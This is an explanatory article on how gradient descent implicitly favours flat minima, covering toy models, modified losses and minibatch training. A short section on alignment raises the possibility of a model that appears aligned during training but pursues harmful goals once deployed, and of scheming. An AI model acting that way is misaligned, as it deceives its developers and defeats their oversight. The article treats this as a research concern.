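# Implicit regularisation of gradient descent toward flat minima, and its relevance to AI alignment

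## Background: gradient descent, equally good solutions and flatness

Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the training objective rewards the difference. For gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all modern neural networks, the most studied candidate is a tendency towards flat minima, which are solutions around which small changes to the network's parameters barely raise the error. Machine-learning researchers became interested in flat minima because flatness seemed to correlate with good performance on new data. AI alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, are also interested because if training consistently favours certain solutions, that tendency may help determine what a model does in situations its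 training never covered.

### How gradient descent works

A neural network computes an output from an input x and a long list of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters or weights. The loss E(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training data, for instance the average squared difference between outputs and correct answers. The gradient ∇E(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the opposite way:

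θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − h∇E(θₙ)

Here h is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Full-batch training computes the gradient over the whole training set at every step. This is slow on large datasets, so practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample called a minibatch. The minibatch gradient matches the full-batch gradient on average but differs from it at individual steps, and this difference is called gradient noise.

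As h shrinks towards zero, the steps merge into a continuous path called gradient flow, the solution of dθ/dt = −∇E(θ). Real training departs from this path. A single step of size h lands at a distance of order h² from the point that gradient flow would have reached. These departures matter because a neural network's loss has a great many minima, and the two paths can end in different ones.

### A curve of equally good solutions

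Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, use a model small enough to draw: f(x) = abx, with two parameters a and b. Give it one training example, x = 1 with correct answer y = 1. The loss is then

E(a, b) = (1 − ab)²/2

and it is zero wherever ab = 1. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 0.1) all fit perfectly, as does every other point on the hyperbola. The reason is simple counting: one example imposes one equation on two unknowns. A network with far more parameters than training examples, which researchers call overparameterised, is in the same position on a larger scale, and its solutions typically form a high-dimensional surface, the manifold of minima. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, build their theory on the assumption that such a surface exists, and cite experiments that found essentially no barriers of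 high loss between the minima of real networks.

The point on the hyperbola that training reaches depends on the starting point and, for gradient descent, on the step size h. The remaining error is r = 1 − ab. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate br and b at the rate ar, so a² − b² stays constant and the starting point alone fixes the end point. Gradient descent replaces a with a + hbr and b with b + har. Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − h²r². Unless the steps are very large, the gap between a² and b² therefore shrinks slightly with each step, and training ends nearer to the balanced solution where a = b. From the start a = 2, b = 0, gradient flow ends near (2.06, 0.49), while gradient descent with h = 0.3 ends near (1.97, 0.51). Both solutions have zero loss, and the small difference between them comes from the step size.

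When Barrett and Dherin ran this model, they also found that larger learning rates led to minima with smaller a² + b². They explain the drift with a modified loss, which adds a small penalty on steep slopes to the original loss. Gradient descent follows this modified loss more closely than the original.

### Measuring flatness

The sum a² + b² turns out to be exactly the curvature of the loss at each minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. On the curve ab = 1 it is

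| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | a² |

The determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. It belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss stays at its minimum. The other eigenvalue must equal the sum of the diagonal, a² + b², and belongs to the direction straight across it. This second eigenvalue is smallest at the flattest minima, (1, 1) and its mirror image (−1, −1), where it is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01.

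Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, has three common measures. The first is the largest eigenvalue, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction. The second is the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, which gives the average curvature over random directions, as *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* (2023) explains. In the model abx these two are equal because only one eigenvalue is nonzero. The third is how far the loss rises, either in the worst direction or on average, when the parameters shift by a small distance ρ. It needs no second derivatives. In the model abx, a shift of 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss to about 0.01 starting from (1, 1) and to about 0.5 starting from (10, 0.1).

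For small ρ, the worst rise at a minimum is about ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue, and the average rise is proportional to the trace. Wen and colleagues prove that, as ρ goes to zero, penalising the worst-direction rise selects the minima with the smallest top eigenvalue, while penalising the average rise selects those with the smallest trace. These need not be the same minima, so "flat" is ambiguous unless an author names the measure. For example, a minimum with eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0 has a larger top eigenvalue but a smaller trace than one with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2. The largest eigenvalue at a minimum always lies between the trace divided by the number of parameters and the trace itself, but for a network with a billion parameters those bounds differ by a factor of a billion.

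The Hessian H of a large network is too big to write out, since a billion parameters give it 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers instead compute its product Hv with a chosen vector v, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors, and the Lanczos method uses repeated products to approximate the eigenvalues. Both are standard tools, as *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) describes.

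In the toy model, every point on ab = 1 gives the same function, f(x) = x, so the sharp solution at (10, 0.1) and the flat one at (1, 1) give the same output for every input. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* objects to most flatness-based explanations of generalisation because real networks allow similar rescalings.

### The flat-minima hypothesis

The idea that flatness is desirable came from a new training method that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994). Their full account, *Flat Minima* (1997), defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error is low and the network computes almost the same function throughout. They argue that because approximate weights are good enough at a flat minimum, they can be written with fewer digits than the weights at a sharp one, which gives the network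 a shorter description. By the minimum description length principle, a formal version of Occam's razor, such a network should overfit less.

Their algorithm, flat minimum search, turns this into a penalty by adding a term to the loss. The term falls as the volume of a box around the solution grows, where the box is a region in which the outputs stay nearly constant. In one experiment the networks had to classify points from 200 noisy examples, and no method could get below 9.27% error. Ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit. Ten trained with flat minimum search from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it, having in effect switched off all but one of their hidden units. The tasks were tiny by present standards. Plain gradient descent overfitted, so the comparison is no evidence in its favour, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber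 had to add flatness to the objective to get it.

Two decades later, researchers applied the hypothesis to ordinary training. Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with very large batches did worse on test data than networks trained with the usual 32 to 512 examples per step, although both fitted the training set. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, compared batches of 256 with batches of a tenth of the training set on six networks. They measured sharpness as the largest percentage rise in loss they could find in a small box around the solution. The values below are averages over five runs, using the larger of the two box sizes they tried.

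| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 (images) | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
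| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 (images) | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy on every network. Keskar and colleagues attributed this to small batches having gradients noisy enough to push the parameters out of narrow basins, so that training settles only in wide ones. A second experiment, in which they trained with small batches and then switched to large ones, fits this explanation. The large-batch run ended in a flat minimum with good test accuracy only if the switch came late enough.

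The evidence is only a loose correlation, though. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than a hundredfold while accuracy fell by 0.2 points. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% with large batches, slightly above the small-batch figure, but its minimum was still sharp, at 469. Other effects of batch size could also explain the accuracy gap. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports later work that attributed the gap to the small number of parameter updates in large-batch runs and closed it by adjusting that number, the remedy named in the title of *Train longer, generalize better* (2017). In a University of Toronto lecture, *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference*, Grosse (2022) points to batch normalisation, a common network component that rescales activations using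 statistics of the current batch and regularises more strongly when batches are small. All six networks in the table used it.

### From fitting the data to behaving safely

Training data determine what a model does only on the inputs they contain. Take a model with two inputs, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example in which both inputs and the correct answer are 1. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, but on the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the output is w₁, which could be any number. Whatever makes training favour one fitting solution over another is called its inductive bias, and the worry in alignment is that a bias nobody chose may determine how a capable model acts after release. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the worst case as a model that looks aligned throughout training and pursues harmful goals once deployed. The agenda includes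 the question of which choices of optimiser and architecture make training favour helpful or deceptive behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in *You Are What You Eat* that testing alone cannot give assurance of safety, because two networks with equal training performance may compute their answers in essentially different ways. It is unclear whether the theory of optimisers can explain deceptive behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, in *This motivates research into LLM inductive biases*, suspected that "inductive bias" in machine learning usually refers to something much lower-level than scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend.

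An argument that flatness makes models safer needs three claims: that training favours flat minima, that flat minima generalise better, and that better generalisation means safer behaviour. Writers often treat these as one claim, but any one can be false while the other two are true.

Whether training favours flat minima depends on the algorithm and the loss, and in simple models researchers can work it out mathematically, without test data. The answer is disputed. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solve a model in which SGD tends toward solutions where the gradient varies little from batch to batch, not toward flat minima as such. Depending on the noise in the training labels, these solutions can be the flattest minima or arbitrarily sharp ones.

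Whether flat minima generalise better is a question about test error, so Grosse lists it separately from the effect of batch size on sharpness. The two toy models show why we cannot expect a general law linking flatness to test error. In the model abx, the minima differ in sharpness but compute the same function. In the two-input model, they compute different functions but all have the same Hessian, with a largest eigenvalue of 2, so flatness does not distinguish them. Gradient descent is still biased in that model, since it always ends at w₁ = w₂ = ½ when started from zero. Whether flatness predicts test error in real networks depends on those networks and their data, and experiments are needed to establish it.

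In machine learning, generalising well ordinarily means making few errors on new examples from the same source as the training data. Safety also depends on how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs and which of several goals it carries over to them, since it can pursue the wrong goal very competently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues sketch a case in which flatness itself would do harm. A broad basin holds a simple, misaligned solution, while a narrower one holds the complex solution the developers wanted. For part of training, the broad basin is favoured even though its loss is higher. This is a theoretical possibility, not an observation of a misaligned model, but it shows that a flat solution is not necessarily safe.

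## Theory: deriving the modified loss of gradient descent

Gradient descent is an instance of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. Euler's method evaluates the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a time h, and repeats. For gradient flow the velocity is −∇E(θ), so one Euler step is exactly the gradient descent step θ − h∇E(θ). Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, uses the term "discretisation drift" for the gap between the steps and the flow.

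Numerical analysts can describe this gap using backward error analysis, which Barrett and Dherin trace to work by James Wilkinson in 1960. While ordinary error analysis measures how far the computed points lie from the true solution, backward error analysis looks for a slightly different equation whose exact solution passes through those points. The new equation then describes the algorithm's behaviour, and is usually easier to study than a long sequence of steps.

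### Matching the flow to one step

Let the unknown equation be gradient flow plus corrections in powers of h:

dθ/dt = −∇E(θ) + h g₁(θ) + h² g₂(θ) + …

The task is to choose g₁ so that following this flow for a time h leads to the point that gradient descent reaches in one step. Start at θ and expand the position after time h as a Taylor series:

θ(h) = θ + hθ′ + (h²/2)θ″ + terms of order h³

The velocity θ′ is the right-hand side of the flow equation, −∇E + hg₁ to the order that matters here. The acceleration θ″ is the rate at which the velocity changes as the point moves. Since the gradient changes at the rate Hθ′, where H is the Hessian, the acceleration is −Hθ′, or H∇E to leading order. Substituting both and collecting powers of h gives

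θ(h) = θ − h∇E + h²(g₁ + ½H∇E) + terms of order h³

The gradient descent step is θ − h∇E and nothing more. The h² bracket therefore has to be zero, so

g₁ = −½H∇E

To turn this into a statement about the loss, differentiate the squared gradient norm ‖∇E‖². By the chain rule its gradient is 2H∇E. The correction is therefore −¼∇‖∇E‖², and the flow to first order in h is

dθ/dt = −∇Ẽ(θ), where Ẽ(θ) = E(θ) + (h/4)‖∇E(θ)‖²

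Ẽ is the modified loss, and Barrett and Dherin named its second term implicit gradient regularisation. This penalty has a plus sign because gradient descent overshoots gradient flow. As gradient flow descends into a bowl, the slope decreases and the flow slows down, while gradient descent keeps its initial speed for the whole step and travels further. A flow can match this distance only by moving faster where the curvature is high, and the term −(h/2)H∇E adds the extra speed.

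The same expansion gives the local error, which is the distance between the end points of the flow and gradient descent after one step from the same start. Ordinary gradient flow differs from the gradient descent step by about (h²/2)H∇E, an error of order h². The modified flow cancels that term, leaving an error of order h³.

Barrett and Dherin write the penalty as the product of two factors, the mean squared gradient over the m parameters and a "regularisation rate" of hm/4. They predict that larger networks receive more regularisation because the rate increases with m. But m cancels in the product, and the theorem alone gives only (h/4)‖∇E‖². They acknowledge that they chose to make the rate proportional to m, and they defend the choice with experiments.

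Carrying the expansion one order further gives g₂ = −⅓H²∇E − (1/12)∇³E[∇E, ∇E], where ∇³E is the array of third derivatives. In general, this second correction is not the gradient of any function, and a direct calculation shows that it is not one even in the two-parameter model abx. Gradient descent therefore still has a modified equation past first order, but it may have no modified loss. Barrett and Dherin assume in their recipe for higher corrections that all the corrections are gradients, but their theorem uses only the first, which is a gradient.

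### A check on a quadratic loss

The loss E = λθ²/2, a parabola with curvature λ, allows an exact comparison. Its gradient is λθ, so one gradient descent step multiplies θ by 1 − hλ. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies θ by e^(−hλ). The modified loss is (λ/2)(1 + hλ/2)θ², a slightly steeper parabola, and its flow multiplies θ by e^(−hλ(1 + hλ/2)). With λ = 1 the numbers are:

| | h = 0.1 | h = 0.05 |
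|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent step | 0.9000 | 0.9500 |
| Gradient flow | 0.9048 | 0.9512 |
| Modified flow | 0.9003 | 0.9500 |
| Error of gradient flow | 0.00484 | 0.00123 |
| Error of modified flow | 0.000325 | 0.000041 |

Halving h cuts the error of gradient flow to about a quarter and the error of the modified flow to about an eighth, as expected for errors of order h² and h³.

Training takes many steps, and the errors accumulate. Halmos and Hanin (2025), in *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme*, state that over any fixed training time T, the modified flow stays within a distance of order h² of gradient descent. A run of length T contains T/h steps, so errors of order h³ per step add up to order h² overall. For ordinary gradient flow, the total error is of order h. On the parabola with h = 0.1, ten steps of gradient descent reduce θ to 0.3487 of its starting value, compared with 0.3679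 for gradient flow and 0.3499 for the modified flow. The constant in the bound depends on T and may grow quickly with it, so the theorem does not guarantee that the modified flow and gradient descent stay close in a run of unlimited length.

The parabola also shows that the method fails once hλ reaches 1. Below that, the flow that exactly reproduces gradient descent decays at the rate −ln(1 − hλ)/h, which expands to λ + hλ²/2 + h²λ³/3 + ⋯, and the modified loss keeps the first two terms. At hλ = 1, gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step and the logarithm is infinite. For larger hλ, it jumps across the minimum, which no flow along a line can do because the flow would have to pass through a point where its velocity is zero.

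### How the penalty favours flatness

On a parabola there is only one minimum, so the correction changes the speed of training and nothing else. A choice between minima needs a model such as f(x) = abx. With x = y = 1 and residual r = 1 − ab, the loss is r²/2 and the gradient is (−br, −ar). Its squared norm is (a² + b²)r², or 2(a² + b²)E, and the modified loss becomes

Ẽ = E · (1 + (h/2)(a² + b²))

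On the curve of minima, a² + b² is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. So if two points near the curve have equal training loss, the one near flatter minima has the lower modified loss.

The effect on the end point is easiest to follow through the imbalance a² − b², which gradient flow conserves and discrete steps change. For a general training example (x, y), with residual r = y − abx, each step gives

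new imbalance = (1 − h²r²x²) · old imbalance

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, proves this identity for x = y = 1 and builds an exact theory of the model on it. For example, suppose x = y = 1, h = 0.1, and training starts at a = 2, b = 0. The residual is 1, so the first step leads to a = 2, b = 0.2, and the imbalance falls from 4 to 3.96.

The modified flow contains the same effect. Under −∇Ẽ, the imbalance decays at the rate hr², so over a time h it shrinks by a fraction of about h²r². Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², a minimum with ab = 1 and imbalance D has largest eigenvalue √(D² + 4). Reducing the imbalance therefore always reduces this eigenvalue. Running gradient descent to convergence from a = 2, b = 0 gives:

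| Learning rate h | Imbalance after one step | Final imbalance | Final largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | – | 4.00 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| 0.2 | 3.84 | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| 0.3 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 4.14 |

The drift is in the expected direction and grows with h, but it is small, given that the flattest minimum has an eigenvalue of 2. The first-order theory is not very precise at these learning rates. The modified flow accounts for two thirds of the actual change at h = 0.1, where it ends at an imbalance of about 3.96, and for about 96% at h = 0.01.

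Barrett and Dherin ran the model with target y = 0.6, starting from a = 2.8, b = 3.5. At a learning rate of 0.025, the path of gradient descent lay closer to a numerical solution of the modified flow than to gradient flow. The departure from gradient flow was visible because the starting residual is −9.2, so by the identity the first step alone removes about 5% of the imbalance.

The conservation law comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number leaves the product ab, and hence the loss, unchanged. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and Ganguli (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that such symmetries in a network's loss produce conserved quantities under gradient flow, and that finite learning rates break the conservation. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves the corresponding law for products of more than two factors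 and notes that it applies to gradient flow but not to gradient descent.

A neuron with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, has the same symmetry, because doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones does not change the output. A short calculation like the one for abx shows that each gradient descent step changes the difference between the squared norms of the incoming and outgoing weights by exactly h² times the difference between their squared gradient norms. In a badly unbalanced neuron, the smaller weights have the larger gradients, so the step reduces the imbalance. This part of the drift toward flatness therefore also occurs in ordinary networks, although it moves the weights in a direction that does not change the network's function.

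In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) study the loss (w₁w₂⋯w_D − 1)²/2 for any number of factors. They prove that, for a large set of starting points and learning rates, no step of gradient descent increases the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach if it took over from there. Sharpness here is the largest Hessian eigenvalue at that minimum. The theorem covers finite steps exactly, without an expansion in h. In the run from a = 2, b = 0 with h = 0.1, the first step lowers this eigenvalue from 4.47 to 4.44.

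The direction of the bias also depends on how the algorithm takes its steps. Backward Euler is a variant that uses the gradient at the end of the step, so each step requires solving an equation. Halmos and Hanin point out that the correction term in its modified loss has the opposite sign, giving E − (h/4)‖∇E‖². In the model abx, the same calculation shows that each backward Euler step divides the imbalance by 1 − h²r², where r is now the residual at the end of the step. The imbalance grows, and training reaches a sharper minimum than gradient flow would. The preference for flatness therefore comes from the ordinary forward step and does not follow from discreteness alone.

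### Slope, curvature and the direction of the errors

Barrett and Dherin treat the loss as a surface above the space of parameters. The slope of this surface is ‖∇E‖, the tangent of the angle at which it tilts, so the modified loss adds a penalty of h/4 times the squared slope to the original loss. The theorem therefore implies that gradient descent favours shallower slopes locally. From this, Barrett and Dherin predict that the local effects add up to a flatter minimum at the end of training, and they then test that prediction.

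Near a minimum with a single curved direction of curvature λ, a displacement n along that direction gives a loss of λn²/2. The squared slope is λ²n², which is 2λ times the loss. The penalty is therefore (h/2) × curvature × remaining loss, as in the model abx.

With several curved directions, the measure of curvature that is penalised depends on the direction of the vector of remaining errors, ε. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the penalty is (h/4)εᵀKε, where K is a matrix whose entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of their errors. Barrett and Dherin derive this form, up to the scaling of the loss, and identify K as the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the prediction on another. At a point of zero loss, K and the Hessian have the same nonzero eigenvalues. For errors of a given total size, the penalty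 is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of K if ε lines up with the top eigenvector, and to the trace of K if the errors are spread evenly over all directions.

These two measures can move in opposite directions. Hofmann extends the two-parameter model by replacing a with a vector u, so that the loss is ½‖ub − d‖² for a target vector d. With error z = ub − d, one step changes the imbalance ‖u‖² − b² according to

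new imbalance = (1 − h²‖z‖²) · old imbalance + h²(‖u‖²‖z‖² − (u·z)²)

The first term is the familiar damping. The second is zero when u and z point along the same line and positive otherwise, so misalignment between weights and errors adds imbalance.

With d = (1, 0) and a start at u = (0, 1), b = 1, the imbalance is initially zero. Gradient flow keeps it at zero and ends at u = (1, 0), b = 1, where the largest eigenvalue has its lowest possible value, 2, and the trace is 3. Gradient descent with h = 0.1 raises the imbalance to 0.01 in the first step and ends with about 0.07. At that minimum the largest eigenvalue is slightly higher, about 2.001, but the trace is lower, about 2.97, so which minimum is flatter depends on the measure of sharpness. The differences are small, but they rule out any general theorem that gradient descent ends at a minimum whose largest eigenvalue is smaller than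 the one gradient flow reaches from the same start.

### Why the bias acts only through the path

The gradient of the modified loss is (I + (h/2)H)∇E, where I is the identity matrix, so it is zero wherever ∇E is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that, for any non-negative loss, every minimum of the original loss is also a minimum of the modified loss. The penalty is zero at a minimum and never negative, so adding it cannot make a neighbouring point lower than the minimum. The two losses also reach zero at exactly the same points.

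The modified loss therefore cannot rank the minima of an overparameterised model. In the model abx, it is zero at both the flat minimum (1, 1) and the sharp minimum (10, 0.1). Gradient descent that starts exactly at (10, 0.1) stays there. An explicit penalty on curvature, such as the one in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minimum search, would keep pushing the parameters toward flatter solutions after the training loss reached its minimum.

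Halmos and Hanin describe how the modified loss changes the geometry near a manifold of minima. The loss stays constant along the manifold but rises more steeply on either side, because the Hessian H in the directions across the manifold becomes H + (h/2)H². (They print the factor as 2h, but substituting the quadratic approximation into the modified loss gives h/2.) The steepening is greatest where the curvature was already high, so a point away from the manifold gets an extra push along it toward flatter minima. This push disappears as the point reaches the manifold.

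Most of the selection therefore happens early, while errors are large. In the run from a = 2, b = 0 with h = 0.1, the first step accounts for about 65% of the total change in imbalance and the first three for 96%. Barrett and Dherin likewise expect the regularisation to matter most at the start of training. So two runs can reach the same training loss at different minima because one started with a larger learning rate, even if their later learning rates were identical.

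Path dependence also complicates one of their results. In the two-parameter model, they added the penalty to the loss explicitly and report that stronger penalties gave lower error on a test point with x = 0.5 and y = 0.6. But every exact minimum in that experiment satisfies ab = 0.6 and computes the same function, so all of them have a test loss of 0.045, regardless of sharpness. Any difference in test error must come from runs that stopped before reaching an exact minimum. The toy model supports the claim that gradient regularisation leads to flatter solutions, but not that flatter solutions predict better.

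### The limits of the theorem

Barrett and Dherin claim their result only for "moderate" learning rates. The series of corrections does not converge in general, so they have to cut it off at some order. They cite a classical theorem for the case where the gradient is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series, and has size at most M within a distance R of the starting point. For every learning rate below a bound proportional to R/M, there is then a best order at which to cut off the series, and the resulting flow is exponentially close to gradient descent.

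However, the modified loss keeps only one correction, and the best cut-off may come after many. Barrett and Dherin do not calculate when one is enough, and rely on their experiments for the view that it is enough for most learning rates in common use. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar criticism of Kunin and colleagues, that they stop at first order without analysing the remaining error, and derives corrections of every order.

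Outside the range, a step of gradient descent can increase the size of the imbalance in the two-parameter model. By Hofmann's identity, a step shrinks the imbalance only if the product of the learning rate and the residual is below √2 in absolute value. In Barrett and Dherin's run with a learning rate of 0.18, the product starts at −1.66, and the first step changes the imbalance from −4.41 to 7.68. They observed gradient descent jumping back and forth across the curve of minima before it happened to land in a region of low slope. Deep networks need a different analysis when training oscillates without diverging.

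The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, so it also needs a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU activations do not have. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the derivation and notes that the gradient of such a network is only piecewise smooth, with breaks wherever a neuron switches between zero and active. These breaks occupy no volume in parameter space, but a step of finite size can jump over one. The loss E = |θ| is a simple example. Its slope has size 1 everywhere except at zero, so the penalty is constant and the theory predicts no correction, but gradient descent near zero steps back and forth across it indefinitely. Barrett and Dherin's digit-classification networks used ReLU activations, so their experiments test the formula in a setting that the theorem does not strictly cover.

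Where the theorem holds, gradient descent stays in the basin where it began, because every local minimum of the loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss. Implicit gradient regularisation can move the end point along a connected valley, but it cannot carry the parameters over a ridge. This rules out a popular explanation of how training finds flat minima, in which the parameters escape from a narrow basin and settle in a wide one. Keskar and colleagues' account of small-batch training, in which noisy gradients push the parameters out of sharp basins, therefore requires a different mechanism.

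On some loss surfaces, the penalty does not favour any minimum over another. Barrett and Dherin give the example of a Mexican-hat surface, whose minima form a circle and are all equally flat. For the loss (a² + b² − 1)²/4, the gradient at every point lies along the line through that point and the origin. Gradient descent and gradient flow from the same starting point therefore move along the same line and end at the same minimum, unless a gradient descent step overshoots the origin.

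Linear regression belongs to the same class, and is more instructive because its minima can compute different functions. In the two-input model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with its single training example at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the gradient always points along (1, 1), so gradient flow and gradient descent both leave w₁ − w₂ unchanged and end at the same weights. With any number of inputs and examples, a linear model fitted by squared error reaches the solution nearest its starting point, provided that training converges. Its inductive bias therefore comes entirely from the starting point, whatever the learning rate.

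## Theory: modified losses for minibatches, momentum and Adam

The modified loss E + (h/4)‖∇E‖² describes full-batch gradient descent, but most practitioners train large networks with minibatches, and usually with momentum or Adam too. Each of these changes the update rule and therefore the correction that backward error analysis gives. For Adam at its usual settings, the correction has the opposite sign.

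### One epoch of minibatch training

Minibatch gradient descent divides the training set into m batches with losses E₁, …, Eₘ, whose average is the full loss E. An epoch is one pass through all the batches, with one step of size h per batch. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) calculate where an epoch ends on average when the order of the batches is random.

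Two batches are enough to show the idea. The first step leads to θ − h∇E₁. The second step uses the gradient of E₂ at this new point, which is approximately ∇E₂ − hH₂∇E₁, where H₂ is the Hessian of E₂. After both steps the parameters are at

θ − h(∇E₁ + ∇E₂) + h²H₂∇E₁

In the opposite order, the last term is h²H₁∇E₂. With m batches there is one such term for every pair, and averaging over all orders gives each of the two versions a weight of one half. The mean position after an epoch is therefore

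θ − mh∇E + (h²/2)(m²H∇E − Σ Hₖ∇Eₖ) + terms of order (mh)³

The sum runs over the m batches. It has a minus sign because m²H∇E includes each batch paired with itself, and no batch follows itself within an epoch.

Now let gradient flow with an unknown correction c run for the same total time, mh. It reaches θ − mh∇E + mhc + (m²h²/2)H∇E. The H∇E terms match, which leaves c = −(h/2m)Σ Hₖ∇Eₖ. This is the negative gradient of (h/4m)Σ‖∇Eₖ‖², so the modified loss is

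Ẽ = E + (h/4m) Σ‖∇Eₖ‖²

With a single batch, this is implicit gradient regularisation again. With several, the penalty splits into two parts, because the average of a set of squares is the square of the average plus the variance:

Ẽ = E + (h/4)‖∇E‖² + (h/4m) Σ‖∇Eₖ − ∇E‖²

The first penalty is the full-batch one. The second measures how much the batches disagree about which way to move.

Suppose a model has one parameter and two batches, whose gradients at some point are +3 and −3. The full gradient is zero, so the full-batch penalty is also zero. With h = 0.1, the minibatch penalty is (0.1/8)(9 + 9) = 0.225, which comes entirely from the difference between the two batch gradients.

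Whether this penalty moves the parameter depends on how the penalty varies nearby. Suppose the batch losses are (θ − 3)²/2 and 3(θ + 1)²/2, which have gradients −3 and +3 at θ = 0. The full loss has its minimum there, so full-batch gradient descent would not move. An epoch of minibatch training from θ = 0 ends at −0.09 in one order and at +0.03 in the other, an average of −0.03. Gradient flow on the modified loss also moves in the negative direction, reaching −0.024 over the epoch. The minimum of the modified loss is at −0.067, shifted from 0 toward the minimum of the more sharply curved batch loss at −1. If the two batch losses had equal curvature, the difference between their gradients would be the same at every θ and would not move the parameter.

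A minimum of the full loss is therefore not always a minimum of the minibatch modified loss, unlike in the full-batch case. Smith and colleagues note an exception for overparameterised models that fit every training example. At such a solution every batch gradient is zero, so the penalty vanishes and the two losses share their global minima. The bias again acts only while the parameters approach the manifold of minima, unless something like fresh label noise keeps the batch gradients different from one another and the parameters drifting.

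### Individual runs and the order of batches

The modified loss describes an average over batch orders, and individual runs scatter around that average. In the example, each of the two runs ends 0.06 from the mean, twice as far as the mean has moved. Smith and colleagues point out that the scatter after an epoch is of order h², the same as the bias, because each example appears exactly once per epoch. If training drew every batch independently from the whole dataset, the scatter would be of order h and would dominate the bias at small learning rates.

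Much of the earlier theory assumed independent draws and compared SGD to a particle jostled by heat, with h divided by the batch size as the temperature. To distinguish the two accounts, Smith and colleagues took n small steps of size h/n on each batch before moving to the next. To first order in h, this leaves the temperature unchanged but divides the implicit penalty by n. Test accuracy fell as n rose, which fits the modified loss better than the temperature account.

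A particular batch order usually has no modified loss, because the term H₂∇E₁ is in general not the gradient of any function. The sum H₂∇E₁ + H₁∇E₂, however, is the gradient of the inner product ∇E₁·∇E₂. Averaging over orders supplies the missing term H₁∇E₂, as does running a second epoch through the same batches in reverse, which Smith and colleagues suggest as a way to make a single run follow the modified loss.

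Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, find a loss for an exact sequence of batches by freezing the earlier gradients at their values at the starting point θ₀. For two steps, with E the average of the two batch losses, it is

Ẽ = E + (h/2)‖∇E‖² − (h/2)∇E₂(θ)·∇E₁(θ₀)

The last term favours points where the second batch's gradient lines up with the first batch's, or is larger. This loss applies only to those two steps, and the next two steps have a different one.

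### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Let Γ be the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and the full gradient. For random batches of B examples from a much larger training set, the expected disagreement is about Γ/B, so the modified loss is on average

Ẽ = E + (h/4)‖∇E‖² + (h/4B)Γ

If individual gradients vary a lot, the last term dominates and the strength of the bias depends on the ratio h/B, so doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged. This agrees with the linear scaling rule, by which practitioners raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. For very large batches, the last term becomes negligible and only h matters. For example, if ‖∇E‖² = 1 and Γ = 1,000, the last term is 100 times the full-batch term at B = 10 and a tenth of it at B = 10,000.

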